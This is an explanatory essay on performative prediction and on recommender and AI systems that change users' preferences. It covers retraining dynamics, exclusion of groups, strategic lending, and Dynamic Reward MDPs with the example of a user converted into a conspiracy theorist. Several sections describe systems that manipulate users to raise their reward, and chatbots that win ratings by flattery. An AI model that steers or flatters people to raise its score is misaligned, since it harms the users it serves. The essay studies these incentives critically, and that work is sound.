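They also asked 1,000 online workers to copy out tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English using an autocomplete system, then rate the system and say whether they would keep using it. The researchers used the answers to simulate how the two groups would grow or shrink. Compared with minimizing average loss, a training method that puts extra weight on the worst-served examples raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from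 0.7 to 0.85, while the other group did only slightly worse. This supports the link between poor service and leaving, but the workers only said whether they would leave, and the tweets were not their own.

*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a performatively stable model can exclude a group entirely. In its example, 70% of users have the value 1 and 30% have the value 0. The model predicts the same number for every user, and its loss is the squared error. In each round, the first group's share grows by a tenth of the difference between the two groups' losses. If the platform refits the model to the current mix of users every round, that share rises from 70% to 74%, 79%, 85%, 91%, 99.8% and then 100%. The average loss falls from 0.21 to zero, which would look like steady progress on a dashboard.

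This happens through retraining alone, without any attempt to anticipate how users will respond. Optimizing for the eventual population would not help, because the eventual average loss is lowest when one of the groups has left. If the platform holds the model at 1, the minority is gone after three rounds, and if it holds the model at 0, the majority is gone after seven. The loss is zero in both cases. A model at 1/2 keeps both groups because it serves them equally badly, but its loss stays at 0.25.

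Standard fairness corrections may not solve this. Jin and colleagues find that penalizing differences in loss between groups, or training for the worst case as Hashimoto and colleagues do, can prevent repeated retraining from converging. They design alternatives that keep retraining stable.

A simpler safeguard is to keep counting people after they leave, at the loss they had when they left. In the example with 100 users, the model that drives 20 away would then still score 0.18, and the platform would choose the model that scores 0.16. This safeguard is harder to apply to a change of taste, because the users are all still on the platform and would now give different answers.

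## The case for performative optimality as good decision-making

People who defend performative optimality start from the fact that a platform can't avoid influencing its users, because it has to put something at the top of the page. If every available policy changes users in some way, a platform that judges policies only by how they do with today's users still changes them, but without considering how. Ignoring an influence also doesn't reliably make it smaller. When people react against forecasts, the naive forecaster that Tsoy and colleagues studied shifts them more than the optimal one does.

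Game theorists commonly model this kind of foresight as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and followers respond. Before choosing a move, the leader works out how the followers would respond to each option. A city that plans a toll on a bridge, for example, should expect some drivers to switch to another route. Strategic classification, the study of people who adjust their data to get a better decision from a model, has the same structure. Miller and colleagues note that performatively optimal classifiers in that field correspond to Stackelberg equilibria. Robert Lucas made a related argument in economics in 1976, when he warned that a government can misjudge a new policy if it relies on data gathered under an old one. On this view, a policy's score should include the steering term for the same reason that a drug's evaluation should include its side effects.

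### How retraining can find the worst model

The problem that Miller and colleagues constructed, in which retraining leads to the worst available model, shows how much a platform can lose by ignoring its own influence. Each data point is a single number z, and the model is a single number θ, which here can be anything from −1 to 1. With the constants set to convenient values (γ = β = 1 and ε = 0.75 in their notation), the loss and the population's response are

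loss(z; θ) = −θz + θ²/2, with z = 0.75θ once the platform has deployed θ

We can think of θ as how strongly a platform promotes cooking (if positive) or travel (if negative), and of z as how strongly its viewers lean the same way. The first part of the loss rewards the platform for promoting what viewers favour, and the second part is a cost of promoting anything heavily. A negative loss is a gain. Putting z = 0.75θ into the loss gives

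PR(θ) = −0.75θ² + 0.5θ² = −0.25θ²

The performative risk is therefore 0 at θ = 0, the worst choice, and −0.25 at θ = 1 and θ = −1, the best choices.

Suppose the platform starts at θ = 1 and retrains. Its viewers have z = 0.75, and the model with the lowest loss on them is θ = 0.75. Once the platform deploys that model, z falls to 0.5625, so the next retraining lowers θ to 0.5625.

| Round | θ | Loss on the viewers used for training | Performative risk |
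|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | – | −0.250 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.281 | −0.141 |
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.158 | −0.079 |
| 3 | 0.42 | −0.089 | −0.044 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each new model looks like an improvement when the platform tests it on current viewers. In the first round, the loss on these viewers falls from −0.250 to −0.281, but it rises to −0.141 after they respond to the new model. The platform keeps updating the model this way and ends up with the worst one it could have chosen.

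This depends on how strongly viewers respond. Retraining converges to θ = 0 whenever ε is below 1, but θ = 0 is the worst model only when ε is above 0.5. If ε is below 0.5, the platform loses more from heavy promotion than it gains, and θ = 0 is the best model.

The example illustrates the opposing worry equally well, because the platform's whole gain comes from steering viewers. If it switches from the stable model to θ = 1, its loss on existing viewers rises from 0 to 0.5, because it is heavily promoting something they don't care about. The loss then falls by 0.75 as they come to care about it. The platform would gain the same amount by switching to θ = −1, so its loss doesn't depend on whether indifferent viewers become cooking fans or travel fans. Some viewers might be glad of a new interest, but the loss would be the same if they weren't.

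### Accurate forecasts that explain nothing

A forecast can come true and still be worthless, which is a problem for anyone who accepts that platforms should think ahead but wants forecasters simply to report the truth. In the 1950s, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a published forecast can come true even though people react to it. Perdomo shows that a forecaster who can randomize can always find such forecasts efficiently, as long as outcomes stay within a known range.

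His demonstration uses the earlier example in which every fixed forecast is off by one percentage point. The forecaster can get around this by tossing a coin between two nearly equal forecasts, say 50% and 50.1%. The true probability is 51% after the first and 49.1% after the second, so the forecasts and the true probabilities both average 50.05%. Any test that treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike will show almost no error, and the forecaster can shrink the remaining error by moving the two forecasts closer together.

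This forecaster passes the tests by predicting "about 50%" every time. These predictions explain nothing and have the worst expected error in the problem (about 0.25, against 0.01 for a forecast of 0 or 1). Perdomo proved that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, a forecaster who passes a suitable set of calibration tests is performatively stable. Methods that aim only at calibration therefore lead to stability and can perform much worse than the optimum.

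In this construction, almost any probability becomes correct once the forecaster publishes it. The forecaster is therefore more or less choosing the outcome, and accuracy seems a strange basis for that choice.

### Choosing a loss that rewards good outcomes

The purpose of medicine and teaching is to change people. Perdomo points out that we predict health outcomes to cure disease, and poverty to relieve it. Teachers often try to change what people want as well as what they can do. A literature teacher, for example, hopes students will come to enjoy novels they would once have given up on, and few people would call that manipulation. A rule against steering people would prohibit good medicine and teaching as well as the harmful things platforms do.

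Defenders therefore say that when an optimal policy does harm, the loss is usually at fault. An example of self-fulfilling forecasts from Miller and colleagues, adapted here to exam marks, shows how much the optimal model depends on the loss. Students score on average whatever the model predicts for them, and their marks vary more when the prediction is higher. Every model is then stable, because its predictions are right on average. Under squared error, the optimal model predicts zero for everyone, because every student then scores exactly zero and the model makes no errors. If the loss is instead −y, where y is the mark, the optimal model makes the highest predictions available, and students get the highest average marks.

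A designer can also combine accuracy with other aims. Miller and colleagues suggest that a lender might want to predict defaults accurately and also keep the average default rate low, which it could do by adding a penalty to the loss. Retraining treats the current population as fixed, so the penalty is the same for every model and doesn't affect which one is chosen.

The drug from earlier, which helps 25% of patients under an honest forecast, shows the difference. Suppose a clinic adds a penalty for each patient the drug fails to help. The figures are based on the same response as before, with patients doing somewhat better when they expect the drug to work.

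| Penalty per patient not helped | Forecast after retraining | Optimal forecast | Share helped under the optimal forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 16.7% | 23.3% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 25% | 33.3% | 26.7% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 30% |
| 5 | 25% | 100% | 40% |

When a clinic raises the penalty to reflect how much it cares about recovery, optimizing performative risk helps more patients, while retraining gives the same forecast as before. This is hard for critics of steering to answer, because a criterion that ignores a policy's effects also ignores its benefits. But to get the extra recoveries, the clinic overstates patients' chances once the penalty is above 0.5. With a penalty of 5, it tells all of them that the drug is certain to work, when it helps 40% of them. A clinic that values both recovery and honesty has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

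Because so much depends on the loss, Kim and Perdomo look for a way to choose it later. One of their simple cases has two kinds of people and two possible decisions, such as two kinds of student and two teaching programmes. Suppose a student has an 80% chance of graduating from the programme that suits them and a 20% chance from the other. With y = 1 for graduation, the school should match students to programmes if the loss is 1 − y and mismatch them if the loss is y. Kim and Perdomo call a model a performative omnipredictor if it supplies a near-optimal decision rule for every loss in a chosen collection, even when the losses conflict. A basic logistic regression fails here because it only adds up the separate effects of student and programme. Neither has an effect on its own, so the model predicts a 50% chance of graduation for everyone.

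Kim and Perdomo prove that omnipredictors exist and need not be much more complicated than the losses and decision rules they cover. They also show how to learn one from an experiment that assigns decisions at random. A school could use this method to learn how its students respond before choosing a goal, although the same model would also work for someone who wanted fewer students to graduate. The result covers yes-or-no outcomes and assumes that decisions affect only the outcome, not who the students are or what is in their records. So it doesn't cover a platform whose dissatisfied users leave, or applicants who alter their data to get a better decision.

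Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) argue in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that social welfare should guide the design of learning systems, which supports the reply about the choice of loss. They define welfare as a weighted average of how much each person benefits, with weights that a policymaker chooses. Maximizing accuracy is then a special case in which everyone benefits equally from a correct prediction and has the same weight. In their example, a school predicts which students will pass an exit exam if they get extra help, and gives the help to those students. Even perfect predictions would not show how much each student gains from passing.

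Rosenfeld and Xu also observe that research on performative prediction has mostly pursued accuracy and treated people's behaviour as an obstacle, so the reply describes what designers could do more than what they have usually done. A platform that earns money from clicks may know of a better loss and still have no reason to adopt it. Choosing a loss is also often harder than the examples of graduation and recovery suggest. Most students and patients wanted those outcomes from the start, but no similar outcome is readily available for a viewer who has come to love cooking.

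### Costs to the people a model classifies

Izzo and colleagues designed an algorithm to find performative optima, but they object that the "favorable" distribution it seeks is favorable only for the model's objective. When the data describe people, the algorithm steers them toward behavior that makes them easy to classify, which may not be best for them. The researchers add that steering can also benefit both sides, and they recommend studying the population that an optimal model produces as well as the model's loss.

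Lending offers a clear case of the conflict. Suppose that a bank scores applicants from 0 to 100, with equal numbers at every score. Everyone with a score of 50 or more would repay a loan, and no one else would. Applicants can raise their scores without becoming any more likely to repay, and a loan is worth up to 20 points of effort to them. If they all know the cutoff and respond perfectly, the bank's choices look like this:

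| Cutoff | Applicants the bank misjudges | Average effort for applicants who would repay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 0 points |
| 60 (lowest stable cutoff) | 10% | 1 point |
| 70 (performatively optimal) | 0% | 4 points |

With a cutoff of 70, everyone who started between 50 and 70 raises their score to reach it, no one below 50 finds the effort worthwhile, and the bank gets every decision right. With a cutoff of 60, half of the people who raise their scores to reach it would repay, so the bank sees no reason in its data to move the cutoff. The last column shows the *social burden*, the average effort that people who deserve a positive decision must make to get one. By anticipating how applicants respond, the bank avoids bad loans but quadruples the burden on good borrowers.

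The numbers are invented, but the pattern is known. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) cites earlier findings that social burden is higher when the decision-maker moves first and anticipates the response than when neither side moves first, a case closely related to performative stability. The paper's own result compares a bank that assumes its applicants are perfectly informed and rational with banks that make other assumptions from a broad class, in which applicants never spend more than a loan is worth and never do worse when the cutoff falls. For decisions based on a single score, and under mild conditions, the bank that assumes perfect rationality chooses the highest cutoff and imposes the highest burden.

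If that assumption is wrong, the bank is worse off too. If nobody in the example adjusts their score, the best cutoff is 50, and a bank that sets it at 70 turns away a fifth of all applicants, even though everyone it turns away would have repaid. Real people seem to respond imperfectly. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite a field experiment in Kenya in which participants earned a reward if an app predicted that they had a high income. Even those who could see the app's formula varied widely in how they responded, although they tended to change their behaviour in the right direction. When Jagadeesan and colleagues instead assumed that people respond with some random error, the optimal cutoff and the burden were both lower.

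A defender of optimality can fairly say that a better model of people would reduce some of this harm. It would not change the difference between 60 and 70 in the table, where the bank already understands its applicants perfectly. The remaining defence is again to change the loss, this time to include the applicants' effort. A regulator might insist on this, but it would reduce the bank's profit.

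### A simulated lender that anticipates its borrowers

In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a lender takes its effect on borrowers into account. They simulated 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with characteristics based on real income data, and the men start out richer. When a borrower repays a loan, both borrower and lender gain. Each approval encourages the borrower's group to apply more often, and richer groups also apply more.

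Palit and colleagues compared a standard reinforcement learner with one that also accounts for how the population responds to its policy. They gave both learners several goals, all including profit, and averaged the results over ten runs. The wealth gap is the difference between the average wealth of men and women at the end.

| Learner | Goal | Profit (millions) | Wealth gap | Men's wealth gain relative to women's |
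|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Profit only | 1.09 | 3,138 | 10.4 times |
| Anticipates response | Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.7 times |
| Anticipates response | Profit and equal approval rates for creditworthy men and women | 7.44 | 1,087 | 4.0 times |
| Anticipates response | Profit and a small wealth gap | 4.91 | 47 | 1.0 times |
| Anticipates response | Profit and the wealth of the poorer group | 1.27 | 3,082 | 0.1 times |

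When profit was the only goal, anticipating the response raised profit almost sevenfold and cut the wealth gap by more than half. This supports the view that foresight need not come at other people's expense, but it doesn't prove that borrowers were better off. In the simulation, borrowers lose nothing by defaulting, and the standard learner ended up approving almost everyone, so its borrowers may have been richer overall despite the wider gap.

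The choice of goal mattered at least as much as foresight. Only the goal that directly penalized the wealth gap nearly closed it, and the lender still made about two-thirds of the maximum profit. The standard learner, given the same goal, left a gap of 745 and made only 0.37 million. Rewarding the poorer group's wealth backfired, because women's wealth grew about ten times as fast as men's, which left a gap almost as large as before, but in women's favor. These results depend on response rules that Palit and colleagues wrote themselves. They present the simulator as a way to compare methods and don't claim that it predicts the effects of real lending.

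Equal approval rates did little to narrow the wealth gap because the lender met that goal early and then pursued profit. Men applied more often, received more loans and pulled further ahead in wealth. By the end, only 1.8% of women received a loan in a given period, down from a peak of around 5% to 7%, while the share of men receiving one kept rising. The approval rates still looked fair because they covered only applicants, and women had gradually stopped applying.

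## Which of a user's changing preferences should judge the result

Critics and defenders of performative optimality agree that the loss should reflect what matters. They disagree when a policy changes what people want, because "what users want" then no longer specifies a single loss. On the platform with two tastes, the same ten steps were worth 7.8 or 1.4, depending on which taste is used to score them.

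### A model in which the judge can change

Carroll and colleagues call their extension of reinforcement learning a *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process* (DR-MDP). It has five parts:

- a set of states of the world, s
- a set of states of mind, c, which cover anything that affects a person's evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and moods
- a set of actions, a
- a transition function, T(s′, c′ | s, c, a), which gives the chances of the next state of the world and the next state of mind
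- a reward function R_c(s, a, s′) for each state of mind

In a DR-MDP, a person in any state of mind can evaluate any step, including steps that happen when they are in a different state of mind. People do this in ordinary life, such as when someone objects today to being happily deceived next year.

A policy is optimal with respect to a state of mind c if it maximizes total R_c over all steps. The problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every state of mind the person could reach.

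For example, a system can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If the system does nothing, Bob keeps his original preferences or returns to them. The original Bob rates doing nothing at 10 and conspiracy theories at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates doing nothing at −100 and conspiracy theories at 100. The totals over ten steps are as follows.

| Who judges | Never influence Bob | Influence Bob at every step |
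|---|---|---|
| The original Bob judges every step | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist judges every step | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bob judges each step as he is at the time | 100 | 800 |

The problem is normatively ambiguous because each Bob thinks the other's favourite policy is terrible. An engagement metric corresponds to the last row, where one step at −100 and nine at 100 add up to 800.

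Concluding from the last row that the system should convert Bob, since 800 is more than 100, assumes that the two Bobs' ratings are comparable and that we can measure how well a life goes by adding up its moments. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. One might also argue that the original Bob would have objected more strongly if the change were so bad. He would have to rate the first step below −800 to change the result over ten steps, and lower still over twenty. But the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own ratings in response, and each could keep adjusting his ratings to outweigh the other's forever.

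### Why it isn't enough to model the state of mind

A modeller might include Bob's state of mind in the state and use a single reward function that depends on it. This may help a system predict what Bob will do. But the modeller must still choose a reward for the step that turns him into a conspiracy theorist, which Bob rates at −100 beforehand and 100 afterwards.

The obvious choice is to judge each step by Bob's state of mind when it begins. This is the rule in the last row of the table, so a modeller who uses it has decided who should judge, perhaps without noticing. If the modeller doesn't specify which state of mind counts, that question is still open.

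### Eight possible judges

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The third column gives the best policy under each objective if Bob starts as his original self and the system has at least three steps.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What happens to Bob | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step, as they are then | Converted | Favours turning people into someone who gives higher ratings |
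| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back on every step | Converted | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, looking ahead to every step | Left alone | Can lock people in, or pursue an ambition that makes them miserable |
| Natural-shift reward | The person as they would have been at each step without the system | Left alone | Gives no credit for helping someone change for the better, and can still influence people |
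| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but only under policies that leave their preferences to develop as they would have without the system | Left alone | Rules out welcome changes, and often leaves little to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no thought for later steps | Left alone | Can still favour quick influence such as clickbait, and gives up planning |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designer | Depends on the version | Someone has to choose, and serving that version can still change the person |
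| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become, each with a veto | Left alone | Often permits only doing nothing |

**Initial reward.** If the result is judged by what users wanted at the start, the system gains nothing by making them easier to satisfy, but it also protects whatever preferences they happen to start with. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy by this standard is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he recovers by chance. Asking him regularly what he wants may not help, because he will ask for more conspiracy theories as long as the influence works.

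The cooking game Overcooked offers a less dramatic case. Suppose a player at first enjoys only delivering finished soups, but comes to enjoy whichever task they do. Each soup takes three onions but only one delivery, so someone who enjoys carrying onions has three enjoyable moments per soup instead of one. A robot teammate that maximizes real-time reward has a reason to block the plates until the player starts carrying onions and becomes easier to satisfy. A robot that maximizes initial reward instead has a reason to stop the player from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when adding onions would help the team, in case the player starts to enjoy it.

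Optimizing initial reward can also change people in ways they come to hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry, and keeps pushing after he comes to hate it, because his earlier self would have approved. Parfit thought we can't escape this problem by judging a life from outside time, since every judgement is made by a person at a particular moment.

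**Final reward.** This objective is based on the idea that people judge better in hindsight. Suppose Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant finds that soothing her worries about her health leaves her more satisfied in the end than reminding her of them. She goes back to fast food, content with the result, although she might have been horrified by it when she made the request. With Bob, a single step is enough to make conversion the best policy, because he gives a rating only after he has been converted. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance between this objective and the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare answers after reading them. An answer can then win by flattering the reader or sounding authoritative.

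Under the **unambiguous desirability** objective, a policy is acceptable only if every reachable version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among acceptable policies, the system must pick one where any alternative that is better for some versions is worse for others. The objective works well for someone stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher, if the stuck person, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is worst. An assistant may then encourage either career, but the objective doesn't determine which.

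One drawback is that a single objection is enough to block a policy, even if it comes from a version of the user who would exist only if the system created them. A conspiracy theorist whom Bob will never become can therefore block a policy that the actual Bob would like. The comparison also needs a policy of doing nothing, which is hard to define for a recommender.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has suggested compromising by taking a weighted average of what a person's different selves want. For Bob, this favours leaving him alone only if the original Bob gets more than about 65% of the weight, so equal weights would favour converting him. Averaging makes the choice explicit, but someone still has to set the weights, and a person who reconsiders them at every decision may form an inconsistent plan.

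### The same numbers in a different story

Suppose Bob's numbers describe Diana, the tired person whom an AI trainer can nudge to exercise. While tired, she dislikes nudges as much as Bob at first dislikes conspiracy theories. Once energized, she wants more of them. The same numbers could describe a student whose literature teacher keeps assigning difficult novels. The student hates the first one, loves the rest, and would drift back to old habits if the teacher stopped.

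Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but would want the trainer and the teacher to carry on. The states, actions, transitions and rewards are the same in all three stories, so a general rule that uses only these must recommend the same thing each time and contradict at least one of those intuitions. Carroll and colleagues conclude that even if a correct answer exists, the mathematical structure may not be enough to identify it.

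A fair objection is that the model leaves out what matters, such as the fact that conspiracy theories are false. A designer who knew which story applied could write a different objective for each. This is manageable for a fitness app, but a social media feed influences hobbies, travel plans and political views at once, and its designer can't write a separate rule for every possible change.

The main candidates for what to add are what people want to want, whether they approve of the change afterwards, how it came about, and whether they could have resisted it.

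### Preferences about preferences

A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences. Ashton and Franklin give the example of someone who enjoys a film but wishes they didn't. People also have preferences about what causes them to change. They may be happy for studying a subject to change their tastes, but unhappy for a company to do so without asking.

Meta-preferences distinguish many cases that look alike in the reward table. If tired Diana already wishes she were someone who exercised, the nudge serves that wish. Bob presumably doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist. Alice made her meta-preference explicit when she told the assistant to refuse her later requests. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item might change a user and ask for consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers about content.

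Ashton and Franklin also argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. A fast-food restaurant on the corner can change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. But a serious illness can change deeper commitments too, and they concede that a recommender might learn to shift a user's meta-preferences and then change the user with full consent. A system might also change any higher preference we used to judge that shift. And a meta-preference isn't always the right standard. If Alice wanted to avoid junk food only because of an eating disorder, her later request could be the healthier one.

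*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) turns meta-preferences into limits on the policies a system may use to improve a person's well-being. One limit, *bounded influence*, applies to the distance between the person's expected preferences under the chosen policy and under a baseline policy. That distance must stay below a cap at every step, and its total over time must stay within a budget.

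This would rule out a sudden conversion like Bob's, but with the same baseline it would also rule out an equally large change in the student. Kanwal and Tran therefore let the baseline depend on context, so it might be minimal intervention in one setting and a human tutor in another. This again requires a judgement that can't be made from the numbers, since someone has to decide whether a system is more like a tutor or a propagandist before measuring its influence. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their limits reflect value choices, and that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when a person's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

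Another of their limits forbids a system from increasing factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences. This limit does separate Bob from Diana, assuming the trainer tells her the truth. But it helps little with matters of taste, because a person's preference can shift from travel videos to cooking videos without any factual error.

### Approval afterwards

The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as judged by themselves afterwards. This explains why we don't usually resent our teachers. But Bob the conspiracy theorist also approves of how he was changed. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term *preference laundering* for a process in which a system's own objectives gradually become part of what its users want.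 Users will approve more sincerely the more completely this happens.

Under Pettigrew's stricter test, a person must approve both before and after. Bob fails it, but so does the student who hated the first novel, at least if we count only present feelings. Pettigrew softens the test by letting people give some weight to the values they hold at other times. Tired Diana might then approve of the nudge because she cares about what her energetic self wants. But whether she passes depends on how much weight she gives that self, and a persuasive system could try to change that weight.

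An older debate concerns how much satisfaction is worth when people have adjusted to their circumstances. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If only satisfying wants counts, keeping the grapes from him does no harm, since he no longer wants them. Jon Elster argues in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that such *adaptive preferences* pose two problems for utilitarians who aim to satisfy people's desires. First, it seems wrong to count the fox's contentment in favour of keeping the grapes from him. Second, in the extreme case where people adapted to anything, whatever we did would satisfy them, so we couldn't use their satisfaction to decide what to do.

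A platform faces the second problem when several policies would each produce users who are happy with that policy. In the example Miller and colleagues constructed, turning indifferent viewers into cooking fans gave exactly the same loss as turning them into travel fans.

Elster argues that the fox's desires change through a blind process that he doesn't control. A Buddhist who deliberately learns to want less may end up equally content, but he chose the change. For recommenders, this distinction favours the viewer who sets out to learn about opera over the one who drifts into it because of autoplay. It seems too strict, since most of us picked up our favourite music, food and hobbies without planning to, and don't value them less for it.

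Another objection, from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, is that people who have long been deprived may learn to expect little and say they are satisfied, so their satisfaction hides the deprivation. Nussbaum's *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) applies this to women whose circumstances have taught them to accept less. Sen and Nussbaum would look instead at what people are able to do and be. For a platform, that might mean checking whether users still have time for friends, can concentrate on a book, or come across a range of opinions, however satisfied they say they are with their feed.

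A standard based on people's abilities is harder to game by changing what they want, but someone has to decide which abilities matter. Nussbaum lists ten, while Sen resists a fixed list because people differ in what makes their lives worthwhile. A platform that wrote its own list could easily be paternalistic.

We also shouldn't dismiss every preference that adapts. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many of them are rational and worth pursuing. A runner who injures a knee and comes to love swimming has adapted to a smaller set of options, but it would be odd to tell her that she doesn't really like to swim. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* observes that few people who write about such preferences would ignore them entirely. If a preference adapted to what was available, we have a reason to look at how it formed, but the adaptation alone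 doesn't settle whether to count it.

### How the change came about, and whether the person could resist

Most people would probably first think that somebody manipulated Bob. If we could define manipulation, we could forbid it and allow other changes in preferences. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) examines four features that a definition might use, and each has problems.

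- **Incentives.** A system may gain from changing people and never learn how to do it, or change them by accident with nothing to gain.
- **Intent.** This would pick out systems that change people as part of a plan. But researchers don't agree on how to tell whether a system is planning, and its picture of the world is often hard to extract.
- **Covertness.** People can't consent to influence they don't notice, and may fail to resist it. But hardly anyone understands how a recommender works, so almost everything it does may count as covert, including the things users like.
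- **Harm.** Making organ donation the default works partly through people's inertia, and many would still call it beneficial. To measure harm, we also have to compare people with how they would otherwise have been, and decide by whose standards they are worse off.

Manipulation may not need to be covert either. Ashton and Franklin hold that people can be manipulated even when they know what is happening and how it works. For example, autoplay can keep someone watching late into the night even if they understand how it works.

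We might also ask whether a person came to a new view by thinking it over. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a related distinction for AI systems trained on people's moral judgements, which can change over time. A system should give later answers more weight if they reflect careful thought, but treat the differences as noise if the answers merely fluctuate. It may not be possible to tell which has happened from the answers alone. A test based on careful thought would also exclude many harmless changes, such as coming to like a song, which doesn't usually happen through deliberation.

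Whether someone could have resisted is a little easier to study. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) describes a listener who wants calm music at work but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. The listener decides deliberately whether to start playing something, but impulse determines how long they keep listening. Suppose that once they start, they listen to the singer for 30 minutes on average and to calm music for 10. A platform that maximizes listening time will offer the singer unless the listener turns the singer down more than two-thirds of the time.

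Refusing a song means giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so it is worthwhile only for listeners who look far enough ahead. Shirali proves that listeners who plan beyond a critical horizon can steer the platform towards what they want, while the rest end up serving the platform's goal. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to reject a song, can shorten that horizon considerably.

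The model keeps the listener's interests fixed during a session, so it doesn't show how tastes change. But when people could reject a service's suggestions only by planning further ahead than they do, the model undermines the argument that they must approve of the service because they keep using it. Continued use is better evidence of approval when refusing is easy, but it still isn't proof. Bob could have closed the app at any time, and he may simply have believed what he read.

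### How much of the reply survives

The reply that we should "just choose the right loss" is a good one when a person's different selves agree. Patients want to recover both before they are treated and afterwards, so a clinic that rewards recovery doesn't have to choose which self to satisfy. Even then, the designer has to be careful about adding up ratings from different selves, as real-time reward does, because the total can favour influence that every one of them opposes.

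The reply also has mathematical support. Carroll and colleagues prove that, given a rule for scoring complete histories, we can turn any DR-MDP into an ordinary problem with a fixed reward. The construction stores the whole history in the state and gives no reward until the end, when the reward equals the history's score. If there is a right way to score the history of Bob, or of a viewer who has come to love cooking, some fixed reward expresses it. Changing preferences are therefore no reason to give up on optimizing a policy for its consequences.

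But this makes the reply much less useful than it first appears. The theorem starts from a scoring rule, and the disagreement is about which rule to use. Better data on what people want at each moment won't settle that disagreement, because the example of Bob already assumes that we know all of his preferences and exactly how they change. Someone still has to decide how much his earlier objections count and which kinds of influence are acceptable.

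Critics of steering also have to choose which preferences should judge the result. A platform that refuses to change anyone's tastes favors the tastes people have now, including those that years of recommendations gave them. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that we can find acceptable compromises, since people manage to help friends and children through big changes without a theory of which self should judge.

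The objectives in common use are far from such a compromise. A loss based on clicks doesn't measure what viewers wanted before, whether they wanted to change, or how the change came about. A platform could collect some of this information by surveying viewers early and again later. It is harder to find out what they would have wanted without the platform, because its users have all been exposed to it. Without this information, high engagement from viewers whose tastes the platform has changed is weak evidence that it has served them well.

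## Whether trained systems find and use such shifts

An incentive to change users matters only if training produces systems that act on it. A strong enough optimizer might find any shift in users that raises its score, but the algorithms companies use may not reach the optimum even if one exists. Researchers have studied this by looking for algorithms that reach performatively optimal policies, and by training systems on simulated users to see what the systems do.

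### Algorithms that aim for the optimum

The early methods for performative reinforcement learning reached stable policies. Mandal and colleagues added a regularizer, which smooths the objective, and proved that a platform will then settle on a stable policy if it keeps re-optimizing and its environment doesn't respond too strongly to changes in the policy.

Retraining ignores steering, but an algorithm that takes it into account can still miss the optimum. Consider again the invented platform whose users acquire a taste for clip A or clip B. Suppose that if it serves B a share b of the time, a share b of its users end up with taste B. Its performative value is then

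0.6 − 0.9b + 1.2b²

This value is 0.6 when the platform serves only A, falls to 0.43 when it serves 37.5% B, and rises to 0.9 when it serves only B. A platform that starts with only A and improves its policy in small steps will keep serving only A, even if it predicts perfectly how users respond to each step. To reach 0.9, it would first have to accept policies with lower values.

Chen and Huang avoid this kind of problem by adding an entropy bonus, an extra reward for choosing actions at random. In the two-taste example, a bonus of 0.6 times the policy's entropy leaves a single peak, which small steps reach from any starting point. The peak is at about 88% B, where users' clicks are worth 0.74 to the platform instead of 0.9. So the method finds the best policy for the objective with the bonus, which may differ from the best policy for clicks.

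Their general proof needs a similar condition, that the bonus outweighs the environment's response to the policy. They also assume that transition probabilities and rewards vary smoothly with the policy and change only slightly when it does, and that every state has some minimum probability under any policy. If the bonus is too weak, the policy they find may fall short of the optimum, and the possible shortfall grows with the environment's sensitivity. The guarantee is therefore weakest for easily influenced users, the ones critics worry about most.

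The algorithm nudges the current policy in a random direction and its opposite, then compares the performative values of the two variants. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of which way to move the policy, without needing a model of the users. A platform could do something similar with A/B tests, as long as each test lasted until users had responded. Halving the permitted error takes roughly 16 times as many policy evaluations, so this would be slow with real users.

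*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard policy gradient, which estimates how total reward would change if the policy made some actions more likely. It adds one term for how the policy changes the rewards themselves and another for how it changes the transition probabilities. A recommender trained this way would get credit for changing its users in ways that raise its reward. To compute the extra terms, the platform needs a differentiable model of how users respond.

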